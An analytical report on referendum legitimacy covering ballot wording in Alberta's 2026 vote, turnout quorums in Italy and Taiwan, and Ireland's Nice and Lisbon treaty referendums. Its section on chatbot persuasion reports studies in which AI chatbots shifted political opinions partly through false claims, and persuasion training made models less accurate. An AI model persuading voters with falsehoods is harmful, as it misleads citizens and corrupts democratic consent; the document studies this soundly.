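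The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy criticised the 2013 question as too unspecific, and asked whether it should mention that Britons would lose their rights as European citizens. Kippin and Berry (2013), in *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum*, likewise wanted more debate on how a question could neutrally explain what withdrawal implied. But the two sides disagreed about the implications, and the terms depended on negotiations that hadn't begun. A longer question would probably have put the campaign's disputes on the ballot paper. A second vote, once there were terms to approve, would have dealt with the problem better, but it would also have given the other governments a reason to offer bad ones.

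### Alberta's ten questions

Voters in the Canadian province of Alberta faced all of these problems on 19 October 2026, when Premier Danielle Smith's government asked them ten referendum questions. Five concerned immigration and proof of citizenship at elections. Four sought a mandate to work with other provinces on changing the constitution and taking powers from the federal government (Farrell 2026, *Albertans split in early returns on remaining 9 referendum questions*). The tenth was about leaving Canada.

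The quoted phrases below come from the ballot text in Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026). The percentages are the official ones.

| | Proposal | Government's advice | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Province "taking increased control over immigration" | Yes | 54.8% yes | 70.0% |
| 2 | Public services only for citizens, permanent residents and those with "an Alberta-approved immigration status" | Yes | 52.5% yes | 70.1% |
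| 3 | Other legal residents wait "at least 12 months" for social support | Yes | 53.1% yes | 70.3% |
| 4 | They pay "a reasonable fee or premium" for health care and education | Yes | 51.8% yes | 70.2% |
| 5 | Voters show "proof of citizenship" | Yes | 58.1% yes | 70.4% |
| 6 | Provinces, "and not the federal government", select senior provincial judges | Yes | 45.4% yes | 70.3% |
| 7 | "Abolish the unelected federal Senate" | Yes | 47.3% yes | 70.3% |
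| 8 | Provinces opt out of federal programs that "intrude on provincial jurisdiction" and keep the funding | Yes | 42.4% yes | 70.3% |
| 9 | Provincial laws prevail over conflicting federal ones in provincial or shared areas | Yes | 44.2% yes | 70.3% |
| 10 | Remain in Canada, or start the process towards a binding vote on separation | Remain (Smith) | 74.9% remain | 70.4% |

Smith's government campaigned for a yes on the first nine questions and she personally argued for staying in Canada, while Prime Minister Mark Carney urged voters to reject all nine, according to CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026). Early returns showed three of the four constitutional proposals ahead. By 23 October those three were behind, according to CTV News' *Albertans reject constitutional reform, unofficial results show* (2026).

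Voters followed the provincial government on six questions and went against it on the four that would have moved powers from Ottawa. The government gave almost exactly the same people the same advice on all nine yes-or-no questions, yet the yes share ranged from 42% to 58%, so voters were evidently responding to more than the recommendation.

The wording leaned towards yes, with phrases such as "more sustainable" immigration levels, a "reasonable" fee, an "unelected" Senate and federal programs that "intrude". The polling institute Angus Reid warned in September that the wording might overstate support for some of the proposals. Yet the question about programs that "intrude" got the least support, and the ninth question, on protection "from federal interference", got the second least. Loaded wording wasn't enough to win either vote when the parties and both governments were campaigning.

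Bundling is clearest in the first question. It combined a transfer of authority over immigration with the province's aims in using it: fewer arrivals, more economic migrants, and "first priority on new employment opportunities" for Albertans. A voter who wanted provincial control in order to admit more people could not express that view. The 54.8% therefore reflects support for the policy as much as for the transfer. The eighth question similarly combined the power to leave federal programs with keeping the federal money, the part other Canadians would be least likely to accept.

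The four constitutional questions were also vague about what would follow. Each asked about Alberta "working with the governments of other willing provinces to amend the Canadian Constitution". The constitutional lawyer Robert Hawkes told CTV News that an amendment would need at least seven provinces with half of Canada's population, and abolishing the Senate would need all ten. A yes would have been "step one of a multistage process", giving Alberta a mandate to ask for powers on terms that nobody had drafted.

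The tenth question was unusual because it paired an outcome with a procedure. Voters could choose for Alberta to "remain a province of Canada" or for its government to "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution" and aim for a "binding provincial referendum on whether or not Alberta should separate from Canada". Remaining won by 1,556,316 votes to 520,233, though it got only 54.8% in the riding of Drayton Valley–Devon (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026, *Alberta referendum official results*).

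A vote for the second option did not commit anyone to independence, so people could use it as a protest at little risk. Jason Kenney, a former premier who opposes separation, put committed separatists at 6% to 8% of Albertans and thought the rest wanted to send a message. That is a guess from an interested party, but the ballot offered no way to check it. The two-step procedure still has an advantage over the British one, because a second vote, perhaps with clearer terms, would have followed before anything changed. After the result, Smith ruled out another referendum on the province's place in Canada (White, 2026, *Smith rules out another referendum*).

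The lack of terms also made the question hard to research. Baig (2026), in *Experts eye Alberta referendum as case study on impacts of artificial intelligence*, reports that Aengus Bridgman, who studies online information, described asking a popular chatbot and a search engine whether taxes would be higher in an independent Alberta. The answer might be yes, and a few hours later no. The underlying data keep changing, and there was no tax plan to find.

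### When do campaigns change minds?

The political scientist Lawrence LeDuc compared referendum campaigns in several countries in a 2002 article, *Opinion Change and Voting Behaviour in Referendums*. He found that opinion holds steady when a question touches people's party loyalty, ideology or identity and the parties take their usual sides. It is volatile when the subject is new, the parties are divided, or familiar rivals campaign together. In 1992, for instance, most of Canada's political leaders supported a package of constitutional changes called the Charlottetown Accord. It led in early polls, but about 54% of voters rejected it.

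Alberta comes close to a test because anchored and unanchored questions appeared on the same ballot. In August 2026, a Research Co. poll found that slightly under a quarter of Albertans supported separation. In October, a quarter voted to start the process, so two months of campaigning had apparently changed hardly anyone's mind.

The constitutional questions behaved very differently:

- In August, Research Co. found support for the four proposals between 39% and 46% and opposition between 31% and 40%.
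- In mid-October, Pollara found support between 41% and 43% and opposition between 36% and 48%.
- On the day, 42% to 47% voted yes and 53% to 58% voted no.

Support barely moved while opposition grew by around 20 points. It looks as if undecided voters ended up voting no, which is consistent with status quo bias. Pollara found 11% to 22% unsure about these questions, compared with 5% or 6% on the immigration ones. But the two pollsters may have sampled differently, and both overstated support for the immigration proposals, so part of the shift could be polling error. The polls also can't separate the effect of Carney's advice from voters changing their minds on their own.

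Most technical transfers belong with the unanchored questions. Few people have an identity that depends on which court hears patent cases.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Campaigns can now use AI chatbots to converse with every voter. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with an AI chatbot, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for reduced college fees. The typical chat participant typed about 100 words.

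On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to benefits, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, more than half of each effect remained (0.21 and 0.20 points). Immediately after treatment, support for the fee policy itself was about 13 percentage points higher in both groups. Whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or as an AI made no difference.

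A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, compared a newer model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did better by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, but the share of people who supported each policy did not differ.

In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues claimed larger effects for chatbots in *Nature*. In the 2024 American presidential race, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than advertisements typically achieve. In Canadian and Polish elections the shifts were around ten points. The team also reported large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which the state's voters rejected in 2024. The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, where people's loyalties were strongest, as LeDuc's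 work would predict. The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

A study in *Science* that same month, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

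Participants in all these experiments were paid or recruited to have the conversation, whereas real campaigns have to find people to talk to. Including the cost of finding them, Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, though ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand. Alberta's fee question passed by 73,318 votes, so about 36,700 people switching sides would have reversed it. Persuading that many with chatbots would cost between $1.8 million and $2.7 million, if the effects lasted until polling day and the other side did nothing. Both assumptions are generous, but the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may well be more persuasive.

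*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Respondents judged contact by an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact by a human, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. But the study did not find as consistent a drop in their willingness to take part, so disapproval of AI contact may protect voters less than one would hope.

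In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects much worse from campaigns that use AI. AI can draft a legally sound popular initiative, find the people most likely to sign it, invent thousands of supporters and give each voter a tailored argument. He imagines a European country adopting mass deportations in 2029 with 58% of the vote after such a campaign. He fears that cheaper initiatives will mean more of them, with less public debate and weaker civic groups to answer them. His proposed remedies include labels on AI-generated content and a compulsory pause between an initiative qualifying and the vote.

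The experiments address only part of Altman's argument. He thinks tailored messages will be "vastly more effective than any broadcast message", but Chen and colleagues found no support for this when they compared chatbots directly with advertisements. He also counts the Brexit vote among his early warnings, although campaigners in 2016 had no conversational chatbots. But none of these studies tested invented crowds, faked recordings or automated signature drives. Participants talked to one chatbot, once, and knew they were in a study. Altman's worry about who gets proposals onto the ballot could be right even if chatbots never become more persuasive than a good advertisement.

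### When does an effect spoil the result?

Persuasion alone doesn't undermine a voter's consent, since campaigns exist to change minds, and it is hard to see why a sound argument should count for less because a machine made it. Her consent depends on whether she could tell who was behind the argument, whether it was true, and whether opponents had time to reply. Fake supporters and invented facts undermine consent because they corrupt the information she relies on, and they did so long before chatbots existed.

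A question's wording casts doubt on the result when the margin is smaller than the wording's plausible effect. Alberta's Senate proposal lost even though the wording favoured it, so the bias can't explain the defeat. The fee for temporary residents won by 3.6 points with "reasonable" in the question, so it is fair to doubt that result. Neutral wording and well-known endorsements would remove most of that doubt.

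Bundling is usually acceptable if the parts depend on one another, as in a treaty, and the government claims a mandate only for the whole. It becomes a problem when someone later cites the result as support for one part.

An unspecified option is the most serious defect, because better campaigning can't fix it. Even a British voter who understood the 2016 question perfectly had no way of knowing which arrangement "Leave" would bring. The result was a valid instruction to leave, but very weak evidence that voters consented to any particular terms.

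## Whose consent is it when many people do not vote?

Leave won the 2016 British referendum with the votes of only about 37% of the electorate, even though turnout was high for a referendum. Technical questions can attract far fewer voters. Swissinfo reports that about 34% of the Swiss electorate voted in 2018 on a plan to overhaul the monetary system. In June 2026, 58.9% voted on an initiative to limit immigration, according to its article *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland*.

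Someone may abstain because she doesn't care, doesn't understand the question, trusts other people to decide it, or objects to the vote itself. Only some of these reasons resemble agreement, and the count doesn't show how many people abstained for each.

### Who stays at home

The canton of Geneva records whether each citizen voted, though not how, and gives researchers the records under anonymous codes. *Voter turnout in direct democracy* (Goldberg and Sciarini, 2021) uses them to follow about 210,000 eligible voters on each of 43 federal voting days between 1999 and 2012. Turnout ranged from 25% to 63%, but fewer than 10% of citizens always abstained, and between two thirds and four fifths voted on some days but not others.

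Turnout was 4.7 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in how important voters thought the proposals were, and 2.4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how complex they found them. Voters may well see a technical transfer of authority as both unimportant and complex. Habit mattered much more, though, since a strong record of past voting raised a person's chance of taking part by almost 70 points.

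Dermont (2016), in *Taking Turns at the Ballot Box*, argues that looking at one ballot at a time makes citizens seem more disengaged than they are. He found that about half of eligible voters in the city of St Gallen vote selectively, a quarter almost always vote and a quarter hardly ever do.

However, someone who votes only one time in ten has an 88% chance of voting at least once in 20 ballots. The finding that over 90% of Swiss citizens did so therefore rules out the possibility that half the electorate never votes, but it doesn't show that most people vote often.

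The political scientist Simon Lanz thinks people often skip the questions they know least about. In Swissinfo's *The Swiss are not model democrats*, he gives the example of a doctor who votes on embryo testing but not on an aviation law. If so, a vote on a patent court would attract mainly people who felt able to judge it, which would be reassuring. But *The Underexplored Species* (Sciarini, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2015), a study Lanz worked on, found that selective voters are politically more like abstainers than like regular voters.

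Hessami and Resnjanskij found that complexity also keeps less educated people away more than others. Those who still vote may be better informed, but they are less representative, and as the political scientist Arend Lijphart put it, "unequal participation spells unequal influence". How much this matters depends on whether the people who stay away want something different. Arndt Leininger's dissertation reports that Swiss referendum results were representative more often than not, so unequal turnout doesn't usually seem to produce the wrong result.

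### Quorums and thresholds

Many constitutions guard against low turnout by requiring more than a simple majority. A turnout quorum is the minimum share of the electorate that must take part for the result to count. An approval threshold is the minimum share that must vote yes. A rejection threshold, which Denmark applies to transfers of sovereignty, is the minimum share that must vote no before a no majority can defeat a proposal.

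*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) studies another rule, under which a proposal fails if enough people vote no, even when more people vote yes. The paper calls this a rejection quorum, but "blocking minority" is a better name here because the rule has the opposite effect to Denmark's. With 100 electors, the rules would work as follows.

| Rule | 40 yes, 15 no | 40 yes, 0 no | 40 yes, 35 no | 15 yes, 25 no |
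|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Turnout quorum of 50 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Approval threshold of 30 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Rejection threshold of 30 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blocking minority of 30 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A turnout quorum can let opponents defeat a proposal by staying home when they would lose by voting. This is called the quorum paradox. If the quorum is 50 votes, a proposal with 40 yes votes and 15 no votes passes, but it fails if at least six opponents stay home, because turnout falls below 50. The quorum also doesn't guarantee broad support, since a proposal passes with 26 yes votes and 24 no votes but fails with 49 yes votes and no opposition.

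Boycotters also benefit from everyone who was never going to vote. In an example from the Venice Commission, 48% of electors favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. The 5% can defeat it by staying at home.

A boycott can undermine the secret ballot, because once opponents have agreed to stay away, anyone seen at a polling station probably supports the proposal. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) warn in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* that this exposes voters to social and political pressure.

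### Italy and Taiwan

Italy's abrogative referendums, which ask voters to repeal all or part of a law, are valid only if more than half the electorate votes. In June 2025 Italians voted on five. Four concerned employment law, and the fifth would have cut the residence required for citizenship from ten years to five. Giorgia Meloni's government opposed the proposals and urged people to abstain. Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but did not cast a ballot, according to Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025).

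In Italy's June 2025 referendum, turnout was 30.6% within the country and slightly under 30% once officials included voters abroad (Gagliardi, 2025, *Referendum without quorum, 30% turnout*). All five proposals won majorities but failed because turnout fell short of the quorum. *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum* (Italy News) reports that 87% to 89% voted yes on three of the employment questions. Meloni's party nevertheless told opposition leaders that "it was the Italians who brought you down" (Ara, *The high abstention rate in the Italian citizenship referendum makes it non-binding*). In effect, the party counted every abstainer as a supporter, including those who would have stayed at home anyway.

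Constitutional referendums in Italy have no quorum, so opponents have to vote if they want to win. In March 2026 Italians voted on a reform to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors, which parliament had passed without the two-thirds majority that would have avoided a popular vote. About 53% voted no, with turnout at 58.9% within Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) puts turnout at 55.7%, apparently counting voters abroad.

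A little over a quarter of the electorate voted yes in March 2026, about the same share as on those three employment questions in 2025. Those yes votes made up nearly 90% of the vote in 2025 but about 47% in 2026. The high yes percentages of 2025 are therefore very weak evidence of what Italians thought.

It is harder to say how much of the difference in turnout came from the quorum. Rainsford (2026) notes in *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum* that by March 2026 the referendum had turned into a vote on Meloni's government. That would have raised turnout under any rule. But the same gap appeared in 2016. Labud and colleagues record turnout that year of 65% for a constitutional referendum and 31% for a vote on offshore drilling that had a quorum.

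In Taiwan, a referendum passes only if yes votes reach 25% of the electorate. In August 2025, voters were asked whether the Maanshan nuclear plant should operate again if "the competent authority" found it safe. About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, on a turnout of 29.5%, according to Focus Taiwan (2025). The yes side won 74% of the vote, but this was only 21.7% of the electorate, so the proposal fell about 659,000 votes short of the threshold.

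Anti-nuclear campaigners treated the abstentions as a sign that people didn't want the plant, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*. That seems doubtful, because a survey the same month found 66.4% in favour of restarting it if the authorities confirmed there were no safety concerns, as Arab News' *Taiwan's vote on restarting nuclear plant fails* reports. Li, Ho and Chen, in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, point to voter fatigue after a major recall election less than a month earlier.

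The failed vote didn't settle the matter. President Lai Ching-te called nuclear safety a scientific issue that a single vote couldn't resolve, and in November 2025 the economy ministry said restarting two plants was feasible.

Serbia had abolished its quorum before it voted on constitutional amendments in January 2022. The amendments passed with 60.24% in favour on a turnout of 30.65%, according to the Venice Commission's *SERBIA* opinion, so about 18% of the electorate voted for them. In Taiwan, a proposal to reopen a power station failed even though a larger share of the electorate voted for it.

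### Do quorums lower turnout?

Researchers have found that turnout quorums lower turnout. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, studied referendums between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union. Abstention was more than ten percentage points higher where there was a turnout quorum. They found no such effect for approval thresholds. But countries with quorums may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that quorums caused the higher abstention.

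The 2019 experiment by Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg avoids that problem. They put 216 students in Heidelberg into groups of nine and randomly assigned each student to support either change or the status quo. Voting had a random cost, and students earned money if their side won. To stand in for civic duty, the researchers also paid students a small reward for voting, enough to make it worthwhile for about a quarter of them whatever the result.

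When supporters of the status quo expected to be slightly outnumbered, 46% of them voted under simple majority rule. That share fell to 25% with a turnout quorum of four, but was 43% with an approval threshold of three and 61% when four no votes could block the change.

The turnout quorum also made the less popular side more likely to win. When six of the nine students wanted change, the status quo's chance of winning rose from 11% to 22%. When six wanted the status quo, the chance of change rose from 11% to 16%, because some opponents of change stayed home and the quorum was met anyway.

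*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2015) describes an earlier experiment, without the reward for voting, in which approval thresholds also lowered turnout, though by less. The case for approval thresholds therefore depends partly on enough people voting out of duty.

One vote can easily decide the result in a group of nine, but not in a country, where a boycott needs parties to organise it. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models this by letting two parties choose how much to spend on getting their supporters to vote. In its numerical example, expected turnout is 50% without a quorum. With a 40% quorum, the party defending the status quo stops spending and expected turnout falls to 35%, below a threshold it would have passed if there had been no quorum.

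Quorums also defeat proposals in practice. Herrera and Mattozzi cite figures from Oregon, which introduced a 50% turnout quorum for local property tax measures in 1997. Of 1,117 measures, 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those would have passed if turnout had just reached 50%, even if every additional voter had voted no.

### Does a low-turnout yes authorise a lasting transfer?

One argument for accepting a yes vote on low turnout is that everyone had the chance to vote no. Counting abstainers as opponents assigns them a view they may not hold. It also favours the existing arrangement, which voters may never have approved even though it binds everyone too. Andreas Goldberg, who worked on the Geneva studies, told Swissinfo that it is legitimate to let interested people decide, and that low turnout is a problem mainly when some groups never vote.

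Silence is weak evidence of consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 1976 that silence counts as consent only if people know that others will treat it that way, have a reasonable opportunity to object, and can object without serious consequences. A free referendum usually meets the last two conditions. But someone who stayed at home because she didn't understand the question may not meet the first, since she doesn't know what she is allowing. In her criticism of Swiss practice, the legal scholar Léonie Marti similarly accepts abstention as a deliberate choice, but not when it results from "cognitive overload and structural barriers".

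Selective participation is also a better defence of low turnout when votes are frequent. A Swiss citizen who misses one ballot can vote again within months, and over the years most people have some say. When a country votes only once on a treaty lasting decades, people who miss that vote have no later chance. A low-turnout yes seems good enough for delegating powers that parliament can take back. If the transfer is hard to reverse, such a vote gives legal authority but rather little evidence that the public agreed.

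When few people vote, a no result only has to meet the standard for a veto, which is lower than the standard for consent. Irish voters met that standard in their first referendum on the European Union's Treaty of Nice, when they rejected the treaty on a turnout of about 35%.

### Matching the rule to the aim

An approval threshold is the best way to make sure that a lasting transfer has real support, because it measures support directly and gives opponents much less reason to boycott than a turnout quorum does. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* generally advises against both turnout quorums and approval thresholds, but accepts approval thresholds for matters of fundamental constitutional significance.

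An approval threshold must be set carefully because it acts as a supermajority rule that gets stricter as turnout falls. A threshold of 40% of the electorate requires 57% of the vote at 70% turnout and 89% at 45% turnout. In 1979, 51.6% of Scottish voters approved a devolved assembly, but they made up only 32.9% of the electorate, short of the 40% threshold, so the transfer failed. The Venice Commission worries about results like this because the majority feels cheated of its victory. The Scottish proposal would have passed with a threshold of 25%, which requires 56% of the vote at 45% turnout.

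A blocking minority rule is better suited to protecting a large minority, because it gives opponents a reason to vote. It also makes change much harder. In the Heidelberg experiment, it raised the status quo's chance of winning by 15 to 18 percentage points when the group was almost evenly split.

None of these rules is a good way to raise turnout, and a turnout quorum is the worst. Compulsory voting would work better, but Goldberg questions the value of decisions made by people with no motivation of their own to vote. Marti also rejects it, because people who abstain because they are confused would still be confused when they voted.

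## What did Ireland's votes on technical treaties show?

Ireland's constitution requires a referendum before the state gives up certain sovereign powers, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this requirement covers European treaties affecting Irish sovereignty. By 2009 Irish voters had decided eight European referendums, more than voters in any other member state (Elkink, Quinlan and Sinnott, *Voting behaviour in the 2009 Irish referendum on the Lisbon Treaty*, 2011). Twice they rejected a treaty and then approved it 16 months later.

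Both treaties were mostly about how the European Union makes decisions. The Treaty of Nice changed the EU's voting rules and institutions to prepare for new members, mainly from eastern Europe. The Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting to more subjects, strengthened the European Parliament and created a full-time president for the meetings of national leaders. The table includes the 1998 vote on the earlier Treaty of Amsterdam for comparison.

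| Vote | Yes | No | Turnout | Yes as share of electorate | No as share of electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, May 1998 | 61.7% | 38.3% | 56% | 33.9% | 21.0% |
| Nice, June 2001 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 35% | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| Nice, October 2002 | 62.9% | 37.1% | 49% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 46.6% | 53.4% | 53% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| Lisbon, October 2009 | 67.1% | 32.9% | 59% | 39.4% | 19.3% |

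### Nice and the people who stayed at home

The No side won in 2001 with almost 49,000 fewer votes than when it lost in 1998, which suggests that the result was not a turn against Europe. The political scientist Richard Sinnott, in *Attitudes and behaviour of the Irish electorate in the first referendum* (2002), points out that the Yes vote fell from 34% of the electorate to 16%, while the No vote fell only from 21% to 18.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair because people also voted on the Good Friday Agreement on the same day in 1998, which probably raised turnout.

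Sinnott used constituency results to estimate how people who voted in 1998 behaved in 2001. About 53% of Yes voters stayed at home, compared with 36% of No voters, and another 13% of Yes voters switched to No. He considers the difference in turnout by far the largest cause of the defeat.

A rough calculation mostly supports him. If the 1998 Yes voters had stayed at home only as often as the No voters, about 152,000 more of them would have voted. If they had split like the other former Yes voters who turned out, the Yes side would have narrowed the gap by about 67,000 votes and still lost by about 9,000. If the estimates are right, the people who changed sides mattered too.

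In a survey of 1,245 adults that August and September, 44% of non-voters said they had stayed at home because they lacked information or didn't understand the issues, up from 25% after the Amsterdam vote. Another 20% said they weren't interested, and 15% said they had been away. Some may have said they didn't understand because it sounded better than not caring, so Sinnott also compared people who chose to abstain with people who voted. Each step down a four-point scale of understanding multiplied the odds of abstaining by about five, after he allowed for age, class and opinions on Europe. This confirmation is less independent than Sinnott says, because people rated their own understanding, and did so after the vote.

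His factual questions are better evidence. On three questions about European politics and institutions, 63% of respondents got none right and 2% got all three. Yet 92% knew when euro notes and coins would arrive. People can evidently learn a dull fact about Europe if it affects their money and the authorities repeat it often enough. The treaty met neither condition, and only 8% felt they had a good understanding of it by polling day.

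Among No voters, 39% gave lack of information as a reason. "If you don't know, vote no" had been a slogan of the No campaign in 1998, and many people seem to have followed it. Voting No for that reason is a respectable use of a veto, but it tells us little about what these voters would have thought of the treaty if they had understood it.

Before the 2002 vote, the government obtained a declaration on Irish neutrality from other EU leaders and added to the constitutional amendment a ban on joining a common European defence. It had also set up a National Forum on Europe for public debate. The Yes vote doubled, from about 453,000 to 906,000, while the No vote barely changed. Only 14% of No voters now cited a lack of information.

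### Lisbon and the 42%

Low turnout can't explain the Lisbon defeat in the same way. Turnout in 2008 was slightly higher than in 2002, and the No vote grew from 18% of the electorate to 28%. Three teams of pollsters tried to find out why voters rejected the treaty.

- Gallup telephoned 2,000 adults on 13–15 June, immediately after the vote, for Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008). Eurobarometer is the European Commission's polling programme.
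- RED C telephoned 1,002 adults on 16–18 June for a newspaper and a group of political scientists.
- Millward Brown IMS polled 2,101 eligible voters on 24–31 July and ran twelve focus groups, for the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Post Lisbon Treaty Referendum Research Findings* (2008).

The most quoted figure about the referendum comes from the government's survey, in which 42% of No voters gave a lack of knowledge, information or understanding as their main reason, and 46% of abstainers gave it as their reason for not voting. Eurobarometer's lower figure for No voters, 22%, is a share of all the reasons they mentioned. They gave about one and a half reasons each, so roughly a third of them should have mentioned this one, although the summary of the Eurobarometer results puts the share at a quarter. Whichever figure is right, most No voters had some other reason.

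Commentators have paid much less attention to what Yes voters knew. In the Eurobarometer survey, 32% of the reasons they gave were that the treaty was in Ireland's best interest, and 19% were that Ireland had benefited from the EU. Only 5% were that the EU would take decisions more effectively, which was the treaty's main official purpose. When interviewers asked whether the treaty was good or bad for Ireland, 14% of Yes voters and 20% of No voters didn't know. Voting Yes out of general goodwill towards Europe can be sensible, but it is weak evidence that voters consented to transferring those particular powers.

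Many voters also went against their own parties. Fianna Fáil, Fine Gael and Labour, which together had won about eight in ten votes at the 2007 election, all supported the treaty. But according to Eurobarometer, 40% of Fianna Fáil's voters, 49% of Fine Gael's and 55% of Labour's rejected it. Elkink and colleagues suggest that party cues work badly in Irish referendums on Europe because parties that normally oppose each other are on the same side.

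### Did false beliefs decide the 2008 vote?

Many people held false beliefs about the treaty. In the government's survey, 33% thought it would introduce conscription into a European army and 34% thought it would end Irish control over abortion policy, as reported in The Irish Times' *Lack of understanding main reason for Lisbon No vote*. More than 40% thought it would end Ireland's corporation tax regime, according to the same newspaper's *Failure to inform voters doomed Lisbon*.

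People who held these beliefs were more likely to vote No, according to figures Sinnott gave that November to a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (*Discussion with Professor Richard Sinnott*, 2008). Of those who believed the treaty had a conscription clause, 33% voted Yes, compared with 61% of those who didn't. On abortion, 67% of people who held the belief voted No, and 64% of the others voted Yes.

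If a third of voters believed the conscription story, correcting it would have added at most about nine points to the Yes vote, enough to reverse the result comfortably. That maximum assumes the story alone explained the 28-point gap. The gain would surely have been smaller, because people who already distrusted the treaty would have been more likely to believe bad things about it.

This is roughly what van der Eijk and Marsh argue in *Exploring the Irish vote on Lisbon* (2009), a working paper based on the RED C survey. They found that people who expected the treaty to damage neutrality also tended to expect it to change abortion practice, raise business taxes, increase unemployment and reduce Ireland's influence. These matters are largely unrelated, so they infer a single, diffuse fear that the treaty would make things worse. Moving from none of the five fears to the top of their scale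 raised the probability of a No vote by 72 percentage points, compared with 37 for being dissatisfied with the government.

They also distrust surveys that ask people why they voted as they did, since people may not know their own reasons or may repeat what they have heard. For example, in the 2001 data, only 1% of No voters mentioned abortion, yet people who thought the EU would make divorce and abortion easier to obtain in Ireland were considerably less likely to abstain. Some of them probably welcomed this and voted Yes, which a question about reasons for voting No would not reveal.

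The two teams disagree about whether specific issues caused the treaty's defeat. The government's researchers listed the loss of a permanent Irish member of the European Commission among No voters' concerns. Van der Eijk and Marsh found that neither expecting this loss nor opinions on abortion affected how people voted. The government's own data suggest the same about the Commissioner. Sinnott told the committee that 48% of those who knew about the change voted Yes, compared with 51% of those who thought it wasn't in the treaty.

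A diffuse fear seems a more convincing explanation than a list of separate misunderstandings, though the 72 points probably overstate its effect. After the vote, interviewers asked people about the treaty's consequences, and someone who had just voted No had reason to agree that it would be bad for taxes, jobs and neutrality.

### Would better-informed voters have said yes?

In the 2008 vote on the Lisbon Treaty, 60% of those who said they understood the treaty well voted Yes, compared with 23% of those who said they didn't know what it was about at all. The pattern was similar for factual knowledge of the EU, with 63% of those who knew more voting Yes, compared with 28% of those who knew less.

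Class may explain some of this. About 64% of voters from professional and managerial households voted Yes, compared with little more than a third of working-class voters. But according to Elkink and colleagues, knowledge still predicted the vote after researchers controlled for other characteristics and for attitudes to Europe. Quite a few of the 2008 No votes were therefore mistakes by Lupia's standard, under which a competent voter chooses as she would have with more information. Not all of them were, since about two in five people who felt they understood the treaty well still voted against it.

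Elkink and colleagues analysed a November 2009 survey of 1,002 eligible voters about that year's referendum. People who felt they had understood the treaty were more likely to have voted, but no more likely to have voted Yes once the model accounted for their decision to turn out. Scores on factual questions about the EU made no clear difference to whether or how people voted.

The result for factual knowledge holds only in comparisons of people with the same attitudes to Europe. Without that adjustment, better-informed people were again more likely to vote Yes. Elkink and colleagues think knowledge changed people's attitudes, which changed their votes, whereas in 2008 it had also affected votes directly. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the attitudes came first, and people who like the EU may read more about it.

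Nobody can tell whether voters understood the treaty itself better the second time, which would be more useful to know. The 2009 survey included questions about what the treaty contained, but by then Ireland had obtained guarantees about the treaty's effects. Some respondents seem to have answered about the treaty and others about the guarantees, so Elkink and colleagues judged the answers impossible to interpret.

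### What changed before the second Lisbon vote?

According to a paper for the British parliament (Miller 2009), EU leaders agreed concessions to Ireland in December 2008 and confirmed them in June 2009 as guarantees, to be written into a protocol to the next accession treaty. The leaders stated that the Lisbon Treaty did not affect Irish law on abortion, taxation or neutrality. This was a reassurance, because the treaty had never threatened what many No voters thought it did.

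The leaders also agreed that every country would keep its own Commissioner, which was the only substantive concession. The treaty already allowed this by unanimous decision, so no other country had to ratify a new text. If van der Eijk and Marsh are right, the issue hadn't affected the vote. The concession could still have helped indirectly, by making the whole treaty seem less threatening.

Meanwhile the Irish economy had collapsed. Unemployment rose from 5.5% to 12.9% within a year, and the government nationalised banks and took on their bad debts. Yes campaigners said recovery depended on Ireland's place in Europe. Their opponents accused them of exploiting people's fears and urged voters to punish the government, which was less popular than any before it.

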